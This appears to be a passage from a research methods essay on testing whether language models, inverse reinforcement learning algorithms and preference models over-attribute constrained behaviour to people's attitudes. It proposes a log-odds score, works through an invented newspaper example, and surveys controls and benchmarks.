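Let $p_0$ be the probability the system gives to an attitude before it learns what the actor did, and $p$ the probability afterwards. The system's movement is the change in log-odds:

$$M = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

For an ideal observer, Bayes' rule makes $M$ equal to the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the behaviour is from someone with the attitude, divided by how likely it is from someone without it. The prior cancels out, so observers who start from different beliefs can still be compared. The score divides the movement after constrained behaviour by the movement after free behaviour, then subtracts the same ratio for the ideal observer:

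$$R = \frac{M_{\text{constrained}}}{M_{\text{free}}}, \qquad \text{over-attribution} = R_{\text{system}} - R_{\text{ideal}}$$

A system that ignores constrained behaviour has $R = 0$, and one that ignores the constraint has $R = 1$. Neither value is necessarily correct. The over-attribution score is positive when the system infers too much from constrained behaviour and negative when it infers too little.

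If observers answer on a rating scale, the researcher can replace $M$ with the gap between their ratings of opposite behaviours. Jones and Harris's readers had a ratio of 0.50 (21 points against 42), while the ideal observer in Walker and colleagues' model had a ratio of 0.61, which gives the readers a score of −0.11. With the narrower spread of attitudes, the ideal ratio would be about 0.33 and the readers' score +0.17. The sign of the score for this field's most famous experiment therefore depends on the spread of attitudes, which nobody measured. A new test should measure that spread and how many people comply.

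### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A local newspaper asks its trainees to write a column about moving the town's market to Sundays. A researcher first asks them privately what they think, and half of them favour the move. Some trainees then choose which side to argue. Among them, 90 per cent of those who favour the move write in support of it, as do 10 per cent of those who oppose it, perhaps for practice. An editor assigns the other trainees a side by coin toss. Among those assigned to support the move, 98 per cent of those who favour it write the column, as do 80 per cent of those who oppose it, and the rest refuse.

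A trainee who favours the move is nine times as likely to write a supporting column as one who doesn't if she chose the side herself (0.90/0.10), but only 1.225 times as likely if the editor assigned it (0.98/0.80). The ideal observer's log-odds shift by the logarithms of these ratios. The table compares these shifts with those of a language model and a group of people, all starting from a probability of 0.50.

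| Observer | Probability that she favours the move, chosen column | Same, assigned column | Movement, chosen | Movement, assigned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0.90 | 0.55 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Language model | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.99 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| People | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.82 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

The over-attribution score is 0.31 for the language model and 0.30 for people. Both the model and people interpret the chosen column about correctly but infer far too much from the assigned one.

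One scenario isn't enough, since the model may just have odd views about markets. For each scenario, the researcher can calculate

$$D = M_{\text{constrained}} - R_{\text{ideal}} \times M_{\text{free}}$$

which averages zero if the system discounts correctly. Using $D$ also avoids dividing by a very small number when the system hardly moves after free behaviour. In the example, $D$ is 0.62.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many questions it takes to detect a difference between two models. Adapted to $D$, it becomes

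$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scenarios, $\omega^2$ is how much $D$ varies between scenarios, $\sigma^2$ is how much it varies when the system answers the same scenario again, $K$ is the number of answers to each version, and $\delta$ is the smallest average $D$ worth detecting. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size $\delta$.

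Suppose $\omega^2$ is 0.6, $\sigma^2$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.2, which is about a tenth of the model's movement after a chosen column. The test then needs about 510 scenarios with one answer to each version, or about 200 with five. Five answers to both versions of 200 scenarios make 2,000 answers, or 4,000 with the opposing columns. Adding more answers per version helps less and less, because the test would still need about 118 scenarios even with unlimited answers.

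Reworded versions of the same scenario are not independent test cases. Miller found that treating related questions as independent can make a result look three times as precise as it is. Malberg and colleagues' 1,000 test cases for each bias come from 200 scenarios, so they may provide much less information than 1,000 independent ones. A researcher who tests several models for six errors will also find some effects by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for these chance findings, accounts for related questions and estimates sample sizes.

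### When agreement with people is a failure

The language model in the example agrees with people almost perfectly, so a researcher who used human judgments as the answer key would have missed its error. She might even have penalised a better model that correctly discounted the assigned column.

Agreement with observers is the right standard when a system has to predict what they will think, for instance when it advises someone on how a resignation letter will come across, but not when it has to work out what the writer wants.

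Average agreement can mislead even as a measure of similarity. In Wu and Dreher's study of the physician who discovers fraud, Llama-3.1-8B's average ratings of moral character in four conditions correlated at 0.92 with people's. Yet it rated a physician who kept silent at 4.09 and one who went to a newspaper at 4.08, so it missed one of the main contrasts in the story.

The researcher can learn more by asking the system about its assumptions, such as what percentage of the move's opponents would write the column if told to. If the model in the example answers 80 per cent, its judgment contradicts that assumption. If it answers 44 per cent, its movement of 0.80 follows from the assumption, and the assumption needs correcting. Jennings and Peng did something similar when they fed 127 students' own attitudes and impressions of an essay into their model. With a constraint strength of 0.75, chosen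 to fit the data, the model separated the writers of opposing essays by 1.71 points, the same gap as in the students' judgments.

### Controls

Language models have probably been trained on descriptions of the Castro experiment, so their answers to a copy of it may reflect the published literature. Bose tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before giving their own. The open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine, but conformed 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and told Llama 3.3 70B that it valued group harmony, the model conformed in 46 per cent of trials with the textbook lines but only 4 per cent with invented strings of symbols.

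An error could also go undetected if a model recognises the essay experiment and gives the answer it has learned is correct. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models could recall the items of well-known questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a target score. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording helps when a model has memorised exact text, but new material is needed to detect knowledge that the model has pieced together from many sources. The researcher should therefore invent the scenarios, keep them unpublished and never name the bias.

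New scenarios may change what it is reasonable to conclude. Bose found that a suggested number did not affect gpt-oss-120B's answer when the model had access to the true quantity, but the model nearly repeated the suggestion when the quantity was invented. In that case, the suggestion was the only information it had, so repeating it is not clear evidence of bias. The researcher should therefore work out the ideal observer's answer separately for each new scenario.

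She should also check that the system understood the constraint, by asking it who chose which side the column took. She should ask this after the system has made its judgment, because asking earlier may remind it of the constraint. A case with an obvious answer also helps, such as a column that the editor wrote and printed under the trainee's name. A system that still infers the trainee's attitude from that column has a more basic problem than misjudging how many people comply.

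Researchers should also count refusals. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups, it refused 24 per cent of the time in one condition and 2 per cent in another that differed only in a sentence about the model's personality. A researcher who discards refusals may end up comparing different kinds of answers.

The order of the options can matter as much as their content. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) adds a term for it to the model of choice. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this could be a constant $c$ for whichever option comes first:

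$$P(\text{choose the first}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 + c)$$

If half the trials show the options in reverse order, the researcher can estimate the order effect, $c$, and remove it. The size of $c$ is worth reporting, because choices that depend mostly on order reveal little about how the model reads people.

Each scenario should also appear in several wordings, which count together as one scenario. Bose describes Pagliaro's study of eleven biases in eight models, which found that for most of the biases, the phrasing of the prompt caused more uncertainty than random variation in the answers did. The length of the model's reasoning should vary too, because it changed GPT-4o's predictions about gambles so much. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) offers a simple template with two versions of the same question, one asking for only a letter and one asking the model to reason first. Miller advises against reducing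 noise by making a model's answers less random, because this can change the average answer.

### Taking the constraint away

A value learner's over-attribution score doesn't reliably predict whether it will harm or fail its user, so the most important test is how it performs when the constraint is removed. The algorithm that overlooked the docent predicted donations perfectly while she was there, and its error appeared only when the jar was unattended.

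In the newspaper example, the researcher could let the trainees who wrote an assigned supporting column write another on a side of their own choosing. The ideal observer expects 54 per cent of them to support the move again:

$$0.55 \times 0.90 + 0.45 \times 0.10 = 0.54$$

The language model gives a probability of 0.69 that they favour it, so it would predict 65 per cent. Testers can check this prediction against what the trainees do, without relying on what they said about themselves.

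The researcher can then measure the harm done if the system acts on its errors. Suppose an assistant can sign trainees up for the campaign to move the market. Signing up a trainee who favours the move produces a gain of 1, and signing up one who opposes it produces a loss of 1.5, so the assistant should sign someone up only if the probability that she favours the move is above 0.6. The ideal observer signs up none of the trainees with assigned columns. The language model signs up all of them. Its probabilities imply an average gain of about 0.23 per trainee, but the actual result is an average loss of about 0.12. If the loss from a wrong sign-up were only 1, both would sign everyone up, and the model's error would do no harm.

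For an IRL algorithm, the same measure compares two ways of acting in a new environment. Let $V^*$ be the true reward the actor would get from the best possible plan, and $\hat V$ the true reward she gets from a plan that is best according to the inferred reward. The loss is $V^* - \hat V$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) divides this by $V^*$ and averages over 100 randomly generated environments:

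$$\text{average loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{V^*_n - \hat V_n}{V^*_n}$$

Dividing by $V^*$ makes environments with large and small rewards comparable, but it fails when the best plan is to do nothing, as with the trainees, because $V^*$ is then zero. Villin and colleagues instead use the largest loss in any environment. This is better when one bad failure matters more than many small ones, since an average over museums could be small despite a large loss in the few without docents.

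The new environments should also differ enough from the old ones to expose errors. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that losses grew as the test environments became more varied and less like the original. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), researchers fed hand-made moves in a simple grid world to a learned reward function and found that it differed significantly from the true reward. The learned function could still produce the right behaviour in the original environment, but they could construct a modified environment where it would fail completely.

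### Three kinds of system

An IRL algorithm infers goals from a record of moves, so it needs no controls for wording or recall. The pair is two environments with the same simulated actor, such as a museum with and without a docent. With plenty of data and a correct model, the ideal observer correctly infers the visitor's disposition in both, so the ideal ratio is 1. The algorithm that doesn't account for the docent infers a disposition of 2.5 when she is there and 1 when she isn't, so its ratio is 2.5 and its over-attribution score is 1.5. The researcher should repeat the test with the docent left out of the record, included, and included with a wrong estimate of her influence, because an error in each case needs a different fix.

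A preference model draws its conclusions during training, so testing it requires training two copies. One learns from raters who choose freely, and the other from the same raters after they are told to prefer short answers. Suppose 60 per cent of free choices and 90 per cent of instructed ones favour the short answer. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts short answers 0.41 points ahead in the first model and 2.20 in the second, a ratio of 5.4. If raters follow the instruction equally well whatever their tastes, the ideal ratio is 0, because the instructed choices reveal nothing about those tastes. To measure how much the error worsens the answers, the researcher would train a language model on each reward and let the raters choose freely between the two models' answers. She should also train several copies of each preference model, because two can differ by chance.

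Testing a language-model assistant requires all the controls, and the assistant's words and actions may not match. It might say that the trainee's view is uncertain and then sign her up anyway, so the researcher should ask for a probability in one conversation and give it a task in another. The researcher can also remove the constraint halfway through a long conversation, for instance by having the user mention that the user's boss no longer picks the lunch menu, and see whether the assistant keeps ordering the same food.

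### What existing benchmarks provide

Several benchmarks already contain parts of this design. *AGENT* (2021) tests whether machines understand an actor's goals, obstacles and trade-offs between effort and reward, and compares their judgements with human ratings. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists AGENT's types of trial. In one, the actor's preferred target is at first harder to reach than the alternative, and later both are equally easy. A machine that learned what the actor wants should predict that she will keep choosing the same target, so this trial removes a constraint much as the market example does.

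Newer benchmarks test language models. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), models read a few actions, such as picking up or stacking a block, and judge which of several goals the actor has. In one example, a single action didn't favour any goal, and the model rated all of them equally likely, as an ideal observer with equal priors would. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests whether models can discover a user's unstated preferences through conversation. They generally could, though success varied a lot between tasks, and GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. In part of *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), the model has to infer a user's preference from which of an assistant's options she accepts or rejects. Because the conversation lists the options, a researcher could easily shorten the list to test whether the model accounts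 for how few choices she had.

| Test | Truth about the actor | What changes between cases | Ideal observer | New behaviour or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGENT* | Built into the simulation | The cost of reaching each target | No, human ratings | New behaviour |
| *Towards Machine Theory of Mind* | Implied by an invented diner's route | Whether a restaurant is open | Yes | No |
| Malberg and colleagues, attribution test | None | Whether the model plays actor or onlooker | No | No |
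| *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* | Written by the researchers | How the user reveals her preference | No | New answers |
| Abels and colleagues | Stated priorities | The game | No | New behaviour |
| Villin and colleagues | Known reward | How actions change the world | No | Loss |

IRL researchers usually know the true reward and measure the loss, but their simulated actors tend to choose well. Tests of language models include more human situations, but often lack a true answer or record only the model's stated opinion. None of the tests in the table combines a known attitude, a constraint that comes and goes, an ideal observer and a measure of loss.

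Malberg and colleagues' framework may be the quickest to adapt. It fills two nearly identical templates with details from its management scenarios, and a manual check of 300 cases found only three with flaws that could affect the test. A researcher could replace the actor and onlooker templates with one for a chosen task and one for an assigned task, but would also have to replace the score, which compares the sizes of two answers without reference to an ideal observer.

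A system could still fail such a test because it misread or forgot the facts. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that language models did much better on tests of reasoning about beliefs when a separate program tracked the story's events. It concludes that a benchmark that such a program solves may mainly test reading and memory. The researcher can check for this by giving the system a plain list of facts: who chose the side, what the options were and how many people comply. If the over-attribution disappears, the system had trouble extracting or recalling those facts, and if it remains, the system draws the wrong conclusion from them.
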